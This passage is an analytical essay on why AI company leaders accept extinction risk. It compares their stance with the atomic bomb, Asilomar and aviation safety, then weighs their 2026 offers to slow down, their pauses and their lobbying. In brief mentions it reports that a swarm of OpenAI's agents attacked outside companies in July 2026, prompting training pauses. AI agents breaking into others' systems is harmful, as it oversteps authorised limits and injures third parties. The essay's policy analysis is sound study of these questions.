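In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had overseen the early research on the atomic bomb. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The figure comes from a conversation long after the events, and Bethe later rejected it. He said that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, not just unlikely.

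A calculation of this kind produces a safety margin, not a probability of disaster, which depends mostly on whether the physicists have made a mistake. They made one in 1954, when the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Suppose that one such calculation in 1,000 is wrong, and that a wrong one has a 1% chance of hiding a catastrophe. The risk is then 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit, even if the calculation shows no danger.

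In his 1956 memoir, Compton wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. If he really thought so in 1942, he rejected the logic of an arms race during a world war, against a rival he had good reason to fear. But he was recalling his view 14 years later, and he never had to choose, because the calculations were reassuring.

The danger to everyone made the physicists investigate before they acted, which is a form of restraint. They had an advantage over AI developers because their question was fairly narrow and physics already described the process involved well. Nobody has a similar calculation that could show whether a superintelligence would stay under human control. We also cannot know what the project would have done if Bethe had found a risk of 10%.

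### When biologists stopped

Biologists stopped some worrying experiments in the 1970s, at least for a while. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned to object that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows, all of them did.

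About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to end the pause and to match laboratory precautions to the danger of each experiment. They also agreed that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded.

Laboratory staff would probably have been the first to fall ill, so the researchers did share the danger. But fear for their own health may not have persuaded them. Near the end of the meeting, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be personally liable for accidents, and several accounts say this made agreement easier. Only the person who ran the experiment would face a lawsuit, just as only AI developers would face the penalties Tan proposes.

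The biologists also had much less to lose from restraint than an AI company would today. The pause lasted about seven months and affected fairly few laboratories. Many of them depended on public money, which governments could withhold, and the rules let most of them go back to work. Genentech, which first built a large business on the technique, wasn't founded until 1976. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists in publicly funded institutions should act on such concerns as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. Company scientists already dominate AI development.

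Later experiments suggested the danger was much smaller than the biologists had feared, and the authorities relaxed the rules. So Asilomar shows that scientists can hold back for a few months before they know how serious a danger is, but it is little evidence of whether they would give up a fortune or a place in history.

There are probably many unrecorded examples. If Berg had dropped his experiment after Pollack's call and told nobody, historians would not have known about his decision.

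### What made flying safe?

Airline pilots share the danger with their passengers on every flight, and flying is now extremely safe. The pilots' wish to stay alive surely helps, but the system they work in doesn't rely on it. Regulators must approve an aircraft before it carries passengers, independent investigators examine crashes, and since 1976 American crews have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence.

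Sharing a danger does little to restrain people who don't know about it. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after new software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals, so the pilots had a strong reason to be careful but lacked the information they needed. Rush, by contrast, was well informed but had the power to dismiss what he was told.

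An AI company could have either problem. Its chief executive might override a warning, or might never hear it because managers had softened the message. Fear of death would be a better safeguard if staff could report problems without risking their jobs and someone other than the chief executive could stop a launch.

### What risks do engineers accept?

Yudkowsky and Soares cite no source for their limit for bridges, a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure over fifty years, but the European building code sets a similar target for structures whose collapse would have very serious consequences. Its target for ordinary buildings is about 1 in 14,000.

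| What could happen | Limit or target | Roughly equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of a high-consequence structure in Europe | 1 in 100,000 over fifty years | 1 in 5 million |
| One particular kind of failure destroying an airliner | 1 in a billion per hour of flight | 1 in 330,000 for a plane that flies 3,000 hours |
| Severe damage to the core of a US nuclear reactor | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 |
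| Death of a British worker in a dangerous job | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 |

Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade averages more than 1% a year. That is over ten times the British limit on the risk of death in a dangerous job and over 100 times the target for the risk of reactor damage, which may not kill anyone. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, caused no known deaths.

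Safety limits normally become stricter as more lives are at stake. British regulators consider the risk of an industrial accident that would kill 50 people intolerable if it is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be about 1 in 800 billion a year for an accident that would kill eight billion people. Nobody could show that any new technology met that limit.

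A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which Häggström says should count very heavily. But he won't call the risk forbidden on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to conclusions that few people accept. A 10% risk isn't tiny, so this reason for hesitation doesn't apply to it.

AI leaders could reply that these standards belong to mature technologies, and that pioneers have always accepted more danger. Two of the 135 space shuttle flights killed everyone aboard, a rate of about 1.5%. About 1% of people who climb above base camp on Everest die there. Many capable people evidently accept a 1% risk of death for an achievement they care about, and some AI leaders may too. But astronauts and climbers choose to go, and they mainly risk their own lives.

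A low official estimate of risk doesn't guarantee safety. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, he found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The engineers were much more accurate. An AI executive who admits to a 25% chance of disaster may be more honest than one who claims the risk is negligible.

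Being open about the risk doesn't make it acceptable, though. An engineer who found that a bridge had a 25% chance of collapsing would have to fix it before anyone could use it, even if the engineer offered to drive across it every day.

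## Would AI leaders slow down if their rivals did?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are racing to build superintelligence, but on 30 November 2026 all three asked governments to restrain them with strict limits on AI, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

How AI leaders respond to proposed limits is a partial test of the explanations for why they accept the risk. A leader who proceeds only because rivals would do so anyway should welcome a limit that binds everyone, while one who enjoys the gamble or feels sure of controlling the danger should resist it or accept only a limit too loose to matter. The test is partial because the explanations overlap. A founder who overrates only their own company's safety might be glad to see everyone else restrained, and a leader who badly wants the prize gains little from an agreement, even if competition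 is what keeps them going.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The oldest and most generous offer is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before it did. It would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

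OpenAI could lose the whole prize by keeping this promise, and rivals don't have to give up anything in return. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough to deserve help. The clause also depends on one project being clearly ahead. When several companies are within months of each other, each can say that no particular rival is about to finish first. And OpenAI gave up little by making the promise in 2018, when it had no popular product and AGI seemed far away.

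OpenAI still cited the clause in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but it has never announced that a rival met the condition. The board came closest to the idea later that year, when it discussed merging with Anthropic. But it had dismissed Altman because it didn't trust him to be candid, not because Anthropic was about to build AGI.

### Promises to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the precautions required at each level of dangerous ability. The company promised to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its precautions, whatever rivals did, except in an extreme emergency. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that they would help to define.

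The companies then added exceptions. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger level without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. The weakness of this marginal reasoning is that when one company uses its exception, it can trigger another's.

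In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits Anthropic to stop by itself whenever its precautions fall short. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Race logic predicts this. But a company that found the promise inconvenient might have given the same reason, and it would have had the most reason to do so as its models approached the dangerous levels. The policy did sometimes constrain Anthropic before then. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Those protections made the release more expensive but, unlike a pause, didn't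 stop it.

### The offers of 2026

The table lists the main proposals since July. The last column lists only what the speaker gave up around the time of the proposal, without waiting for anyone else.

| Date | Speaker | Offer | Condition | Cost paid alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Over 1,100 employees of AI companies | Develop tools for slowing AI | The US government supports the work | Very little |
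| September | Amodei | Slow the rate at which models improve | Other companies, then other countries, join in | Letting in outside evaluators |
| 30 November | Amodei | A law with audits and waiting periods | Congress passes it | A delay in training |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman | Limits on how far AI may exceed people | Every leading company agrees | Publishing data useful to rivals |
| 4 December | Kaplan | Work on shared measures of progress | Other companies collaborate | Publishing similar data |

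The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for a slowdown itself. Amodei signed it too, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. OpenAI's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put that need "at some point in the future".

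Six weeks later, OpenAI was asking for someone to slow the race, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman also told staff he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals.

Amodei published his own call within days. He argued that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies in July. He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.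 The second needs coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third needs agreements with authoritarian governments. He added that coordination would allow more time without the companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed him. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman replied that he supported independent auditors and shared standards, but that pacing didn't mean stopping.

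Amodei's November essay makes a more specific proposal, a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would allow safety problems to delay a model. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. With 90-day waits, gaining one of the extra years he wants would take four generations of models.

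Even a selfish leader should accept a 90-day wait if rivals had to wait too. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, 90 days of research would cut the risk by about 0.5 percentage points. A 40-year-old who wants to live to see the benefits of AI needs a cut of only about 0.04 points to make up for the chance of dying during the wait. If everyone waits, nobody's place in the race has to change. Supporting a rule that makes everyone wait is therefore consistent with race logic and doesn't require much concern for other people.

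Altman and Brockman propose that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of humanity's future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Until the first limit is set, even a leader determined to go as fast as possible could sign, because the limit might turn out to be higher than anything the company expects to build soon.

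In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that the leading developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in AI's abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to measure that growth.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. He objected that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which it doesn't capture. These objections are reasons to add other measures, so they don't look like an attempt to avoid a limit. But they also show that the two companies had not yet agreed on what to measure or where to stop.

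### Infeasible or undesirable?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", whereas a leader who kept going only because of rivals would presumably call a worldwide pause desirable but unenforceable. Only one of his reasons, the fear that authoritarian states would build AI first, depends on what others do. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would remain even if every government signed a perfectly enforced treaty to pause. He does say that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people could build AI safely.

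OpenAI has taken a similar position. In 2023 it doubted that stopping AGI forever was possible or desirable, and *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by OpenAI's Altman and Brockman, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". None of the four companies' leaders signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe.

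These leaders are offering to slow down while still aiming to build the same technology. So competition may explain why they move as fast as they do, but it can't be the only reason they continue.

### Why are conditional offers cheap?

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. "I will slow down if everyone else does" is close to cheap talk when agreement is unlikely, because the speaker will probably never have to keep the promise.

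Suppose a leader has no wish to slow down and would lose 100 units if an agreement forced them to. Offering to slow down improves their reputation, which is worth 2 units. The offer is worthwhile if

chance of agreement × 100 < 2

that is, if the chance of an agreement is below 2%. At those odds, sincere and insincere leaders will all make the offer, so hearing it reveals nothing about which kind of leader is speaking. If the chance rises to 50%, an insincere leader who makes the offer loses 50 units on average to gain 2. Only sincere leaders should then still be making it.

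Such statements need not bind anyone. Musk signed the 2023 call for a pause but went on building xAI.

But a nonbinding offer to slow down if rivals do can still be useful. If each leader would prefer that everyone slowed down, none of them has much reason to lie about it, and saying so may persuade the others that restraint is possible. A leader who has made the offer publicly would also find it more embarrassing to oppose a real limit later.

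### What have the companies given up?

Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. For example, a company could stop training while its rivals continued, hold back a finished product, reveal information that competitors want, let outsiders publish unwelcome findings, or give someone else the power to block a launch.

OpenAI has stopped training at least once. Altman said in July that the attacks on outside companies had forced a pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Some of these reports may describe the same pause.

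The pauses are only weak evidence of what AI leaders would do about a risk of extinction, because a company whose agents have just broken into other people's computers has ordinary reasons to stop, such as lawsuits and embarrassment. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Still, OpenAI did stop while its rivals carried on, which suggests that competition leaves a company more room to slow down than the strictest form of race logic allows.

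Anthropic has made sacrifices of this kind too. In 2022 it held back an early version of Claude, partly to avoid setting off a race, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei disclosed a delay in training along with his latest essay.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published data they would once have kept secret. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that OpenAI's perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said this was more than Anthropic had done. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve within two weeks. This is a small example of what Amodei calls a race to the top, though here Anthropic followed OpenAI. Anthropic had already released other figures in *Measurements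 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including how much of its research is done by AI and how it divides its computing power.

Outside evaluators have had real but limited access to AI companies. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence from its October assessment, but not to publish the evidence. In Amodei's September plan, embedded evaluators check that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents and help assess how well aligned its models are, but they can't stop a release.

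The companies' fundraising gives mixed evidence about whether they would slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Basu also describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. Anthropic was going ahead with its own share sale. Its prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

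No leading company has taken the most expensive steps. None has given an independent body a veto over its launches, deposited money it would lose if it launched without a safety certificate, or left the race to help a more careful rival.

### How have they lobbied?

Lobbying is a particularly good test of whether AI leaders would slow down if their rivals did, because a law binds rivals too. The two companies that have made the most detailed offers to slow down have different lobbying records.

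| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California's 2024 bill to require safety plans and testing | Sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
| A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed the ban | Had asked for federal protection from state AI laws |
| SB 53, California's 2025 law on safety disclosure | Endorsed it | Didn't endorse it, and asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
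| Political spending | Gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation | Brockman personally helped to fund a group that opposes strict state laws |

Anthropic sought changes to SB 1047 that weakened the state's power to act before a disaster happened. Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to xAI.

Altman's position has moved back and forth. In May 2023 he proposed that the US government license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) then reported that critics saw OpenAI's sweeping ideas about taxes and working hours as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". In November 2026 he and Brockman said that companies should have to prove their safeguards before going further. Brockman's support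 for this proposal is hard to reconcile with the political group he helped to fund, which began in 2025 with more than $100 million. Brockman may have changed his mind about the danger since then, but withdrawing his support from the group or funding its opponents would be stronger evidence of that than co-signing a blog post.

Anthropic's record is better but still has flaws. Critics attacked a leaked draft of a federal law that the company had written because it would have overridden too many state laws. In an early December post, Amodei admitted that this part was too broad and that Anthropic shouldn't have presented the text as a finished bill (凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*, 2026). He said the company had pragmatically sought the strictest rules that could pass, and that both opponents of regulation and safety advocates had criticized it. He promised to support all five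 parts of his November plan, with federal rules serving mainly as a minimum that states could exceed. The leaked draft would have done nearly the opposite, by overriding state laws before any strong federal ones existed.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders' lead?

Some critics think the companies want limits because the limits would benefit them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). In September he had suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated", according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

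People who favour regulation are suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when he proposed slowing down. The leading company has the least to lose if every company slows down. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

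Whether a limit protects the front-runner depends on its form. A company that is six months ahead keeps its lead if every company must wait 90 days between generations. If nobody may go beyond a certain level of ability, the leader reaches that level first and then has to wait while the others catch up. OpenAI's proposal would therefore shrink a lead, at least until the limit moved, while Amodei's waiting periods could preserve one. Audits would be harder for a small company to afford than for a large one, unless the law exempted developers below the frontier.

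The companies' main defence is that acting alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. OpenAI says shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Amodei argues that Anthropic can do most to improve the industry's behaviour if it is in the lead, though it would still have some influence from further back. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

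This defence is a reasonable answer when someone asks why Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't shut down. It doesn't excuse weakening a law that would bind every American company, because the law would restrain their domestic rivals too. Chinese rivals would remain, but a company that opposed the law for that reason would need evidence that they were close enough behind to benefit.

### How did Washington respond?

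Only governments can impose a limit on every company, and companies may need legal help even to agree on one themselves. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

The Trump administration at first dismissed the danger, and Trump called the fears a hoax. On 29 September he brought the industry's leaders to the White House to sign an Accord on Super Intelligence, which he described as "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. It imposes no slowdown and refers only vaguely to future laws. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Even Nvidia's Jensen Huang,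 who has long played down the danger, was willing to sign, so a signature is little evidence that a leader would accept a real limit.

The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. It had also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But by late October lawmakers and White House officials saw the AI leaders as a serious political liability, as Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs*.

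Congress had passed little by the end of November. That could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, according to Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. As a binding law becomes more likely, a leader who supports one insincerely has more to lose by continuing, so the companies' efforts to change the text of a bill in 2027 should be better evidence of their sincerity than the essays they published in 2026. But Trump could veto the bill, and as long as the companies expect him to, they can support it at little risk.
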